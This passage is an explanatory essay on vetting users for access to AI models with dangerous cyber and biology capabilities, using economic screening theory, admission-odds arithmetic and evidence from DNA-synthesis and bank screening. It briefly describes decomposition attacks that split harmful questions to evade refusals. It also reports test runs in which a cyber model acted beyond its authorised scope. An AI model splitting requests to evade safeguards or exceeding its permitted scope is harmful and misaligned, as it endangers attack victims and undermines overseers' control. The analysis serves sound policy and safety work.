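# Screening users for access to dangerous AI capabilities

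## Why developers screen users, and what they are trying to learn

Developers of large AI models block some uses of their strongest systems by default, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. A hospital's security team often wants the same help as a ransomware gang, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as someone building a bioweapon. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic lifted some of these blocks for vetted users through access programmes. The developer running such a programme has to decide whom to admit, using evidence that applicants mostly supply themselves, and then monitor whether the decision was right. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly in insurance, credit and job markets.

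### One request, two purposes

OpenAI announced its first access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for the programme with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this to find and fix flaws before a release, but someone who has copied a bank's code might send the same words to find a way in. The word "my" doesn't establish who owns the code, because anyone can paste in somebody else's. The skill involved doesn't distinguish the two people either, since defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledged. A request like this, which can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose depending on who makes it and why, is a dual-use request.

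A developer that decides by content alone has to treat everyone who sends the same request the same way. Suppose 1,000 people send it and 10 of them are malicious, and count the benefit of serving a legitimate user as 1 and the harm from serving a malicious one as 500 (all these figures are invented). Serving everyone produces 990 in benefit and 5,000 in harm, so the developer refuses, and 990 legitimate users get no help. If the harm per malicious user is only 50, the benefit of 990 exceeds the harm of 500, so the developer answers, and the 10 malicious users get help too. In general, if a share *p* of the senders is malicious, *b* is the benefit from a legitimate user and *h* is the harm from a malicious one, the developer should answer when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *ph* and refuse otherwise. Either way, one group gets the wrong treatment. A better content filter doesn't help, because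 all 1,000 people send the same text.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe this problem in practice. OpenAI said in February that restrictions meant to prevent harm had historically got in the way of good-faith work. Six months later, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said that the safeguards on its general models can still block legitimate defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about the company's restricted programme for its Mythos model, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. It called making these safeguards both strong and precise a major challenge, because cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses.

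### Verified facts instead of a plausible story

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), a short workshop paper, makes the fullest argument for considering who the user is. Its main example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Wybitul calls turning away the student "over-refusal" and helping the other person "under-refusal".

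Judging answers one at a time understates the danger of under-refusal. An attacker who knows that the system will refuse an openly harmful question can split it into a series of ordinary-looking ones and combine the answers. This is called a decomposition attack, and it works because each one is a dual-use request that the system tends to answer.

Wybitul argues that existing safeguards handle such requests badly because none of them has trustworthy information about who is asking. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model after training, but then it is gone for everyone, including the vaccine researcher. They can also train the model to refuse selectively, or run separate filters over its inputs and outputs. These methods respond to context, but that context comes from the conversation itself, where any user can give the system a reason to help by claiming to work for a hospital.

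Wybitul would have developers use facts that are harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or an official certificate. The proposal has four working parts:

- Together with experts in the field, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by risk. In the paper's illustration for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low-risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate, and viral surface proteins are high.
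- The developer attaches a form of verification to each restricted category: an identity check for the moderate one, a biosafety certificate for the high one.
- A classifier examines what the model is about to produce and works out which category it falls in.
- If the user lacks the credential for that category, the system refuses and names the verification that would unlock the answer. Where the classifier is unsure, the system may answer under closer logging and an extra review.

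Handling a dangerous pathogen involves knowing how to procure it, grow it, purify it and run the specialised equipment. Experts would rate each of these components separately by how often it is used for harmless purposes. Wybitul admits that some harmful knowledge may not be separable in this way, because every component is also essential for ordinary work.

Wybitul considers whether verification is worth the trouble separately for over-refusals and under-refusals. The case is easy for over-refusals, at least in terms of usefulness, because if the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users can still accept the refusal and now have another option. Reducing under-refusals burdens users, who must verify themselves for answers they used to get freely. To put an upper bound on that burden, Wybitul imagines a crude system that demands verification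 for every question about pathogens. A keyword search through the topics of a million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's Claude suggests that this would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing Anthropic filter that wrongly refuses around 0.5%.

The 0.85% figure is reassuring about the average user but much less so about a virologist, most of whose questions might fall within it. It also comes from the free and lower-priced consumer plans, where professional laboratories may be rare. A more serious worry is that using verification to reduce over-refusal could make access less safe. If a developer used to refuse everyone, verification can only add to the people it serves, and some of them may be malicious. Wybitul answers that developers can set requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but the paper assumes the checks are that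 good and doesn't test it.

In the earlier invented example, with the damage kept at 500 per malicious user, suppose the developer serves only those who pass a check. If 90% of the legitimate users and 5% of the malicious ones pass, the benefit is 891 and the expected damage is 250, so the developer can grant a request it would otherwise have had to refuse. If 20% of the malicious users pass, the expected damage rises to 1,000, and refusing everyone is better again. For serving users to be worthwhile, the legitimate users' pass rate divided by the malicious users' pass rate has to exceed *ph*/((1 − *p*)*b*), which is about five here. A check is therefore useless for this purpose if nearly everybody passes it, however official it looks, or if it stops legitimate and malicious users at the same rate.

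Wybitul defines the context missing from a dual-use request as who is asking and for what purpose. A passport or a biosafety certificate directly addresses only who is asking. Developers are therefore using identity as evidence of intention, and they have to assess how reliable that evidence is, since a certified biologist can intend harm and most people without a certificate don't.

### The terms

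Developers want to learn what economists call the user's type, the hidden characteristic that matters to the less informed side. For a health insurer, this might be how ill the buyer expects to be, while for a developer it is whether the user is legitimate or malicious. Most of the theory starts from these two types, though some users, such as an honest applicant with careless passwords, fit neither very well. Screening is any procedure by which the less informed side tries to tell types apart, including asking for a passport or reading the logs afterwards.

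Developers usually offer access in tiers, each with a fixed set of permitted uses, entry requirements and security duties. The tiers on offer at one time form a menu, from which each user chooses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's current scheme, describes a menu of three tiers, ranging from defensive work up to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure.

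A tier's burden is everything it imposes on its user, including price, paperwork, identification, logging, legal liability and delay. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days and for its middle tier in two weeks. In every tier it normally requires data retention, meaning that it stores prompts and outputs so that it can detect misuse. Burdens can be useful for screening because they can weigh differently on different types of user. A security firm with a recent audit certificate can attach it in a minute, while a front company would have to forge one. Logging takes some privacy from honest users, but dishonest users also risk getting caught.

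Finally, commitment is the developer's ability to bind itself now to how it will treat a user later. Applicants put up with burdens because of what they expect to get, and their expectations depend on whether they think the developer will keep its word. Anthropic may, at its sole discretion, review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it cut off a suspected attacker quickly, but it also means that a testing firm that builds its business around the tool can't be sure of keeping it. Commitment can also matter for enforcing penalties, since a developer that threatens to expel rule-breakers may find it hard to follow through when the rule-breaker is a large customer.

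### Hidden intentions and hidden conduct

Insurers have long distinguished two ways they can lose money on a customer they know too little about. Adverse selection happens when people buy a policy because they already know they are likely to claim, and the insurer doesn't know this when the contract begins. Moral hazard concerns what customers do after signing, which the insurer can't see either. A customer who was an ordinary risk at signing may then leave the door unlocked because the insurer will pay for a burglary.

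Access programmes face both. A criminal group posing as a penetration-testing firm (a company that clients pay to attack their systems and report the holes) is an example of adverse selection. An example of moral hazard is a real testing firm that applies honestly but later, under deadline pressure, uses the model on a network it isn't authorised to touch. Better entry checks help with the criminals but do little about the testing firm, which had nothing to hide when it applied.

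This is why developers keep monitoring users after admitting them. OpenAI's February pilot still held admitted users to the ordinary usage policies and still prohibited data theft, malware deployment and unauthorised testing. Developers can enforce such rules only if someone can detect a breach. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced a more permissive model and warned that access might come with limits on zero data retention, the arrangement under which the developer stores no prompts or outputs. The company was particularly concerned about customers who come through other firms' platforms, where it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose. By November, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI had added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches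 what the user is authorised to do.

The same monitoring can help with both problems, since the actions of a malicious user who passed the entry check may reveal his intent. But conduct is weak evidence of whether a user is malicious. A forbidden action in the logs might come from a malicious user, from a legitimate one who took a shortcut, or from a model that went beyond what its user asked. Closer vetting of users does not prevent the last of these, which is a real possibility with models that act on their own for hours. In OpenAI's tests without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of graded runs and its successor in 0.07%.

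### Who knows the type?

How a developer should screen users depends a good deal on who has the information it needs. Sometimes the developer already has all or most of it. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) described the first users of the Mythos model, which were companies that Anthropic had chosen itself. A developer doesn't need an application form to establish that Apple is not a criminal group. A user who states a malicious purpose also removes the doubt. In such cases the developer still has to decide on access and conditions, but it has nothing left to learn about what type of user it is dealing with.

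In the harder and more familiar case, the user knows whether it is legitimate but the developer doesn't. The criminal group posing as a testing firm will say whatever a legitimate firm would say, produce whatever documents it can get, and behave well for as long as that benefits it. Asking the group about itself won't work, and waiting for it to misbehave may not either. The developer can instead look for evidence that the group can't easily produce, or impose a burden that it would rather not bear.

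In other cases, nobody knows at the time of application whether an account will be misused, because the user's type may change later. Someone may steal an honest researcher's account, or an employee of an admitted firm may quarrel with a manager or take a bribe. Every answer on the application was true when it was given, so no question on the form could have revealed the problem. After the change, somebody does know about it. A thief, for example, knows his own intentions, but he never had to apply because the account he stole had already passed its checks under another person's name.

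Several requirements in the current programmes make most sense as protection against this kind of change. OpenAI required everyone with an individual account in its programme to adopt a hardware security key from 1 September 2026. This is a physical device without which a stolen password is of little use. Anthropic makes organisations replace their API keys, the codes by which software logs in to the model, at least every seven days. It also requires background checks on staff for its two upper tiers and caps the number of approved users at 75 and 25. These measures lower the chance that someone other than the approved person is using the model, or limit how many approved people could later misuse it, but they reveal little about what an applicant intends.

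The difference between the last two cases matters most for sequential access, in which the developer grants access in steps, each depending on what the earlier steps revealed. If a user's type may change, a later check can detect a change that happened after the first. If a malicious user has known his intentions all along, he can anticipate the steps and act like a legitimate user, so the developer learns from his early conduct only if that imitation is costly or difficult for him.

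### From proposals to programmes

Screening is only part of a wider cybersecurity strategy called differential access, which shapes who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A developer can promote access to lower-risk capabilities by opening them to everyone and even paying important defenders to adopt them. For riskier capabilities, it can manage access with identity checks and finer controls over who may do what. For the most dangerous, it can deny access by default and admit only a select few. These approaches form a continuum, and the choice depends on the model, how securely the defending organisation can handle the tool, and how much depends on that organisation being safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a similar gradient for AI in general, from anonymous use of educational systems to fully logged use of frontier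 systems by vetted organisations. The information problem is probably hardest in the middle of the range, where there are too many users for the developer to know personally and the capability is too dangerous to give to everyone.

In July 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed detecting and authorising dual-use capabilities at the moment of use among the field's unsolved problems, and Wybitul (2025) described the paper that followed as only a high-level proposal. On 10 December 2025 OpenAI said that a trusted access programme for cyberdefence was coming soon, and the pilot opened on 5 February 2026. Anthropic gave its chosen companies the unreleased Mythos model on 7 April, and a week later OpenAI said it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The same month OpenAI also put its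 life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, behind vetted access (R&D World, 2026). In June O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US administration, an arrangement the company hoped would be temporary. OpenAI introduced two named tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. In early October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its verification programme and set up its three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, at first only for selected Daybreak Red customers.

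## What an application reveals about the applicant

In October 2026, an independent researcher applying for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme needed a passport or similar document, a phone with a camera and a description of his work. A small penetration-testing firm applying for the middle tier also needed a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and paperwork from a recent job. This evidence mostly concerns who the applicant is, whether he can do the work and whether he has permission to do it, and very little of it concerns what he intends to do with the model.

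Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because some sequences could help a customer build a dangerous pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance for these companies. Under all four, companies should identify every customer. When an order contains a "sequence of concern", they should also check whether the customer is a legitimate scientist or institution, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for that sequence. A genuine scientist may pass the first of these checks but fail the second, having no good reason to order a given toxin gene.

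### What each document shows

Anthropic asks for different things depending on the tier and the kind of applicant. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.

| Evidence | Who supplies it to Anthropic | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, with a live selfie on request | Everyone | Identity of the person applying |
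| Legal name, address and registration number | Organisations | Identity of the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | In-house red teams, as one of several options | Competence at protecting itself |
| Testing certificates such as OSCP, GPEN or CREST | Smaller testing firms; other red teams, as one option | Competence of individual testers |
| Recent credit for a reported vulnerability | Testing firms, as one option | Competence, and one instance of good conduct |
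| Client reference, statement of work or test report | Smaller testing firms, any one of the three | Competence, and authorisation for a past job |
| Confirmation that someone with authority approves each test | In-house and government red teams | Authorisation, on the applicant's word |
| Background checks on staff | Organisations in the two upper tiers | Past conduct of staff, on the organisation's word |

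Photo identification ties an account to a person, but by itself it hardly separates legitimate from malicious applicants, because criminals can also have valid passports. Wybitul expects identity services, at under $2 per user, to serve mainly as a deterrent and as an audit trail for investigators after an incident. Both depend on someone being able to act against the user later, so they are weak against a person who lives out of reach of the law or holds someone else's documents. Identification also lets a developer check the applicant against a sanctions list, but Carter and colleagues explain that few countries publish a well-structured list and that different people can share a name. OpenAI's route for individuals includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

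A registration number shows that a company exists, but not who controls it. To test how easily people can set up a company anonymously, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that create and sell companies, in 182 countries. Nearly half of such firms didn't collect the identification that the law requires, according to BYU News' *Money laundering made easy*. Several countries have since introduced registers of companies' true owners, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Anthropic's one-year minimum for smaller testing firms presumably also helps against newly created companies, though a patient group could register one and wait a year.

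An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report shows that an outside auditor has examined how an organisation protects its information. Anthropic accepts either as proof that an in-house red team belongs to an organisation with a security programme. It also accepts the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. Any of these would be expensive for a front company to assemble. They also help show how easily a thief could take over the account. However, an organisation with excellent security can still employ someone who means harm.

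Certificates such as OSCP show that their holders know how to break into systems. That skill makes legitimate users more worthwhile to admit and malicious ones more dangerous. Although requiring a certificate does little to stop skilled criminals, it may still be useful on balance because it keeps out unskilled ones, whom the model could help the most.

A credit for a reported vulnerability is somewhat better evidence of character. If CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, credits a firm with finding a flaw, the firm evidently told someone about at least one of its discoveries, though it might have kept others to itself. Anthropic lists one recent credit in a testing firm's own name as enough evidence for the middle tier, but adds that matching its list doesn't guarantee approval.

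Authorisation matters because the owner's consent is often the only difference between a penetration test and an illegal intrusion. A client reference or a redacted statement of work can show that a past client consented, but the risk of misuse lies in future jobs. For those, Anthropic relies on confirmation from in-house and government teams that each test will be approved in advance. Applicants for the top tier must show that they are authorised to test the type of system in question, and Anthropic reviews these applicants jointly with the US government.

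Background checks concern the past conduct of individual employees, but Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has carried them out. Relying on the employer's word is sensible if the employer is honest, since it knows its staff better than Anthropic does and wants to avoid hiring a thief, but a criminal group will also attest that it has vetted its members.

The remaining evidence is the applicant's own account of his plans. Anthropic asks applicants to describe how they will use the model, and OpenAI may ask which defensive work they want to support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that developers could review a statement of intended use, much as academic institutions review protocols for dual-use research. DNA companies' experience is discouraging, since they report that customers often write only "research purposes",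 according to Carter and colleagues. Longer descriptions can also be hard to interpret. At one workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering had more sympathy for professional screeners after trying to judge the risks of a list of flagged sequences.

Since a malicious applicant can copy what a legitimate one would write, the statement is most useful when the developer can compare it with something the applicant doesn't control. The order form that Carter and colleagues discuss, from the Geneva non-profit IBBIS, asks for a biosafety officer's signature or, failing that, evidence such as relevant publications or grants. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes SecureDNA, which lets a researcher submit an exemption token with an order. The token lifts the block only for the hazards listed on it. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity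 would be the contract for each penetration test. A developer that saw every contract would learn much more than it does from a general promise, but it would also have to handle a lot of confidential paperwork.

### The admission rule

None of these documents proves that an applicant is legitimate, but they can change the odds. The earlier rule for answering a single request carries over to admitting an applicant. Let *q* be the probability that the applicant is malicious, given everything in the application, *B* the benefit of admitting a legitimate user and *H* the harm of admitting a malicious one. *B* and *H* now cover the whole period of access and count only the difference that access makes. *B* therefore leaves out the help that a defender would get from ordinary models anyway, and *H* leaves out the damage that a criminal would do without the programme. As before, the developer should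 admit the applicant when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, or equivalently *q*/(1 − *q*) < *B*/*H*.

The expression *q*/(1 − *q*) is the odds that the applicant is malicious. If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, these odds have to be below 1 to 10,000. A check that applicants must pass changes the odds as follows:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of legitimate applicants who pass).

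Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious, so the initial odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 999. If 95% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones pass the check, the developer admits 18,981 legitimate applicants and refuses the other 999. It also admits 2 malicious applicants on average, or about 1 in 9,500 of those admitted.

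With *H*/*B* at 10,000, this is slightly too many. The legitimate users produce a benefit of 18,981*B* and the malicious ones an expected harm of 20,000*B*, so the developer would do slightly better by refusing everybody. Although the check stops nine out of ten malicious applicants, it lowers the odds that a user is malicious by a factor of only 9.5. To justify granting access, it would have to lower them about tenfold, from 1:999 to below 1:10,000.

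The verdict would also change if 18 of the 20,000 applicants were malicious instead of 20, because admitting those who pass would then be worthwhile. No developer can know the number that precisely, since successful impostors go undetected, and *B* and *H* are at least as hard to estimate. The rule is more useful when the expected benefit and harm are far apart. If the tier were less dangerous and *H*/*B* were 1,000, the expected harm would be only 2,000*B* and the check would be more than good enough. This is a reason to ask for less evidence for less dangerous tiers. Anthropic does something similar within a single application, giving someone who applies for an upper tier but qualifies for a lower one access to the lower tier while the review continues.

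The two malicious admissions are also an average. If the 20 malicious applicants pass or fail independently, there is a 12% chance that none gets in and a 32% chance that three or more do. A developer that could tolerate admitting two ordinary criminals but not a single catastrophe would have to include the catastrophe's harm in *H*, which could then be far more than 10,000 times *B*.

### Adding a second check

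If the developer adds a second check with the same pass rates and independent results, 18,032 legitimate applicants and 0.2 malicious ones pass both, or about one malicious user for every 90,000 legitimate ones. The benefit is now 18,032*B* and the expected harm is 2,000*B*, so admission is clearly worthwhile, though the second check refuses another 949 legitimate people.

But independence is a strong assumption. The malicious applicants who passed the first check may be the ones with the money and patience to pass the second. A group that has registered a company probably also has a company email address and a presentable website. Suppose that 95% of these malicious applicants pass the second check, the same rate as for legitimate applicants. Then 1.9 of them remain among 18,032 legitimate users. The developer has turned away 949 legitimate people without improving the odds, so admission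 is still not worthwhile.

The developer therefore needs to know what share of the malicious applicants who pass the first check also pass the second. In this example, a share below about 90% would be enough, because the first check fell only slightly short. If *H*/*B* were 50,000, the share would have to be below 18%. Documents from issuers that do their own investigations seem the best candidates for a second check. A passport office and a body that accredits testing firms look at different things, whereas a company's website and its description of its own services both come from the applicant. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

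It also matters whether applicants must supply all of the evidence or can choose. An in-house red team has to supply proof of the organisation's security programme, details of the team, a confirmation about authorisation and one further proof of skill. An established testing firm needs only one item from a list of four. If passing either of two independent checks were enough in the example above, only about 50 legitimate applicants would fail, but 3.8 malicious ones would get in, or 1 in about 5,200. Offering a choice helps honest applicants who lack a particular document, but it also lets a malicious applicant pick whichever item is easiest to obtain, so the list as a whole may be little stronger than its weakest item.

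### Repeated applications

Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days, and recommends doing so particularly if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. This policy is reasonable for honest applicants, who may have applied from the wrong account or sent an expired certificate.

Malicious applicants can get around much of the check by reapplying. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of getting in within five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. At the lowest tier, where Anthropic aims to decide within two days, five tries would take a little over five weeks. Nearly all the legitimate applicants also get in eventually, so if everyone who is rejected tries up to five times, the programme admits about 19,980 legitimate users and 8 malicious ones. About 1 user in 2,440 is then malicious, compared with 1 in 9,500 after a single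 round. If tries are unlimited, everyone eventually gets in and the check only delays them.

The tries may not be independent. If the same reviewer sees the same forged certificate, he'll probably refuse it again, so five tries give the applicant little more chance of approval than one. The tries become more independent when different reviewers apply different standards, or when the applicant changes the documents each time. A programme that explains its refusals helps the applicant see what to change. OpenAI's support staff can't give details about the checks behind a failed verification, which keeps useful feedback from both attackers and honest applicants.

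A programme that keeps a record of refusals can do considerably better, because a refusal is evidence that the applicant is malicious. In the example, a malicious applicant is 18 times as likely as a legitimate one to fail the check (90% against 5%). Those who fail once and pass on the second try comprise 949 legitimate applicants and 1.8 malicious ones, a ratio of 1 malicious applicant to 527 legitimate ones. Among those who pass on the third try, the ratio is 1 to 29. A developer that applies the same standard each time therefore treats these groups alike, though their odds are very different and the later ones fall far short of the admission rule. It would do better to ask for something new and harder to fake at each attempt.

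The programme should record why each application failed, because an invented client is strong evidence of malice and a missing page is not. It also has to recognise applicants who return, and identity documents are perhaps most useful for this. Passport numbers are harder to replace than email addresses, and the shell-company research suggests that company names are quite easy to replace. Anthropic allows one application per organisation, but its guidance doesn't mention whether reviewers consider earlier refusals.

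Remembering approvals could help legitimate users in the same way. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user with access since April described opening a new account because his old one couldn't meet new security requirements. He passed the identity check but still got a message that OpenAI couldn't verify him or that his account was ineligible. This is only one person's report, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the refusal that he didn't know about. A programme that linked the two accounts could at least have considered his several months of approved access.

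### Error rates in other fields

The pass rates of 95% and 10% are made up, and measured ones would be better. DNA synthesis is the closest comparison. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 41 real life-science researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern (*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*). Two people with experience in the field divided the profiles between them and checked whether each customer worked where he claimed to, whether the institution did life-science research and owned the email domain, and whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list. Five language models ran the same checks, with and without specialised search tools.

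The people decided correctly whether to raise a flag in 89.0% of cases and the best AI setup did so in 90.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI setup cost $1.18 per customer, including a human review, while the manual work cost $14.04. At those rates, screening 20,000 applicants would cost about $24,000 instead of $281,000, so a developer could afford more checks than with human staff alone.

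These are error rates for single checks, however, and the study didn't evaluate the final decision to ship or refuse. If four checks are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, about a third of customers will have at least one wrong result. On average, the AI setups missed a warranted flag in 15.0% of all email-domain checks on Chinese customers, compared with under 5% elsewhere, often because they let through reputable researchers who used personal addresses. The sample included only 12 Chinese profiles, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

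The bigger limitation is that the customers were all real researchers with a public record, so the study can estimate how often screeners misjudge such people but not what share of malicious customers would pass. Acelas and colleagues also ran a small test with a fabricated customer. All ten AI setups caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted an invented institution whose name resembled that of a real company, and most of those eight attributed facts about the real company to the invented one. One fabricated profile isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests that 90% accuracy on honest applicants may be a poor guide to performance against applicants who are trying to deceive.

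Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested banks with deceptive applicants on a much larger scale. In *Banking bad?*, they set up shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world for corporate accounts. ICIJ, which covered the experiment in 2021, reported that it involved 12 companies, 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Some of the companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or secrecy, and should have faced more scrutiny under international rules. Others came from places such as New Zealand that should have raised no concern.

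In practice the banks barely distinguished between them, if at all, in how often they engaged, offered services or properly identified the owners. About a third of the replies that asked for further documents didn't specify that these had to identify the real owner, so papers for any representative would have been enough. The exception was signs of terrorist financing, which made banks significantly more likely to refuse or not to reply. Even then they tended simply to accept or reject the request, although the rules called for a closer look.

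Under the admission rule, passing a check doesn't change the odds that an applicant is high-risk if high-risk and low-risk applicants pass at the same rate. The comparison between banks and AI access isn't exact, because the risk signals were mostly about where a company came from, which is a crude proxy for malice, and because a bank that replies encouragingly to an email may still refuse the account later. Still, the banks had a legal duty to screen their customers and years of practice. Findley and colleagues think habit may explain the results, since the banks paid as little attention to how much money a customer offered as to how risky the customer was.

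Written rules and practice also differ among firms that create companies. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, sent 2,161 requests for confidential incorporation to 1,639 such firms in 176 countries. They compared the replies with official grades for each country's laws. The grades explained less than 4% of the variation in how firms followed the rule on identifying a company's real owner, and almost none of the variation for two other rules. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. By analogy, a developer's published list of requirements may be a poor guide to how carefully its reviewers apply them.

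No AI developer seems to have published error rates for its own screening. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives even an approval rate in the public guidance for its cyber programme. OpenAI has disclosed that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individual users' access and ask them to reapply, but it doesn't say how many were affected or whether they included people it should have refused. OpenAI's application form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the extra identification and use-case information are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with other safeguards.

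A developer could estimate how many legitimate applicants it wrongly refuses by having a second reviewer look at a sample of refusals. Estimating what share of malicious applicants it accepts is harder, because those who get in look like everyone else. To measure this, it would need test applicants who try to deceive the programme. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned a similar test of DNA companies in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, using customers with different attributes. In July 2026, Carter and colleagues wrote that the consortium was still developing the customer profiles. If a developer refused all of 29 realistic test applications, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of applicants like these would get in. To say that fewer than 1% would, it would have to refuse all of 299.

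## One-off menus: when users sort themselves

A developer that can't tell two applicants apart by their documents can offer both the same menu of access tiers and see which tier each one picks. If the tiers are well designed, each type of user prefers the tier intended for it, so the developer can infer a user's type from the choice. In a one-off menu, the developer sets the tiers in advance and each user chooses once. Economists worked out the theory of such menus for shops and insurers, whose problems differ from an AI developer's in one important way.

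### A shop and an insurer

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a seller who offers a good in several qualities and knows how tastes vary among buyers, but can't recognise any particular buyer's taste. Suppose half the buyers are casual and value each unit of quality at 4, the other half are keen and value it at 6, and a version of quality *x* costs *x*²/2 to make (the figures here and below are invented). A seller who could recognise buyers would sell quality 4 to the casual ones for 16 and quality 6 to the keen ones for 36, the most each would pay. If the seller can't recognise them, the keen buyers choose the cheaper version, which is worth 24 to them and sells for only 16. To sell them the better version, the seller has to cut its price to 28, so that they gain 8 from either version.

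The seller can earn more by lowering the quality of the cheap version. At quality 2 and a price of 8, casual buyers still break even, but keen buyers would gain only 4 from it, so they will pay 32 for the better version. Profit per pair of buyers rises from 18 to 20. If there were at least twice as many keen buyers as casual ones, the seller would stop serving the casual ones.

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models a market in which customers know their chance of an accident and the company doesn't. Suppose each customer has 100, would lose 75 in an accident, and has utility equal to the square root of their wealth. The chance of an accident is 50% for high-risk customers and 20% for low-risk ones, so full cover costs the company an average of 37.50 for a high-risk customer and 15 for a low-risk one. If the company offered full cover at both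 prices, everybody would buy the cheaper policy and the company would lose money. To deter high-risk customers from buying the cheaper policy, the company has to limit its cover to about 17% of the loss. High-risk customers then buy full cover at the high price, and low-risk customers settle for partial cover.

This separation makes only the low-risk customers worse off. High-risk customers gain nothing from it, because they would get the same policy if they were alone in the market. Rothschild and Stiglitz observe that if high-risk customers admitted to being high-risk, low-risk customers could have full cover and nobody would be worse off. A developer can't expect a similar admission from malicious users, because they would lose their access.

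Unlike a developer, the shop and the insurer are both willing to serve whoever wants the product most. Keen buyers are the shop's best customers, and high-risk customers pay for the claims they are likely to make. A developer wants to give malicious users nothing, and a higher fee from them wouldn't compensate their victims.

### Why price alone can't keep malicious users out

Suppose a tier consists of an amount of access *q*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and a burden *t*. (In the admission rule, *q* was the probability that an applicant is malicious, but from here on it means access.) Users are either legitimate (type *b*, for benign) or malicious (type *m*). A user of type *i* gains *v_i q* − *t*, where *v_i* is the value that user places on full access. The developer intends the tier (*q_b*, *t_b*) for legitimate users and (*q_m*, *t_m*) for malicious ones. The tier for malicious users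 may be no access at all.

The menu is incentive compatible if each type likes its own tier at least as much as the other type's:

*v_b q_b* − *t_b* ≥ *v_b q_m* − *t_m*

*v_m q_m* − *t_m* ≥ *v_m q_b* − *t_b*

It also has to satisfy participation, meaning that each type likes its tier at least as much as staying away:

*v_b q_b* − *t_b* ≥ 0 and *v_m q_m* − *t_m* ≥ 0

Whether a menu can separate the types also depends on users' preferences. The single-crossing condition requires that, from any starting tier, the same type will accept more extra burden than the other for a given amount of extra access. A curve through all the tiers that a legitimate user finds equally good then crosses a malicious user's curve at most once. When the gain is *v_i q* − *t*, extra access is worth *v_i* per unit, so the condition holds whenever *v_m* and *v_b* differ. For a more general gain *U_i*(*q*, *t*), the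 same type must have the larger ratio −(∂*U_i*/∂*q*)/(∂*U_i*/∂*t*) at every combination of access and burden. The insurance example also meets the condition. Starting from the same policy, a high-risk customer would give up four times as much income if no accident occurs as a low-risk customer would, for the same small increase in income after an accident.

Single crossing makes it possible to separate the types, but it also determines which of them gets more. If we add the two incentive constraints, the burdens cancel and leave

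(*v_m* − *v_b*)(*q_m* − *q_b*) ≥ 0.

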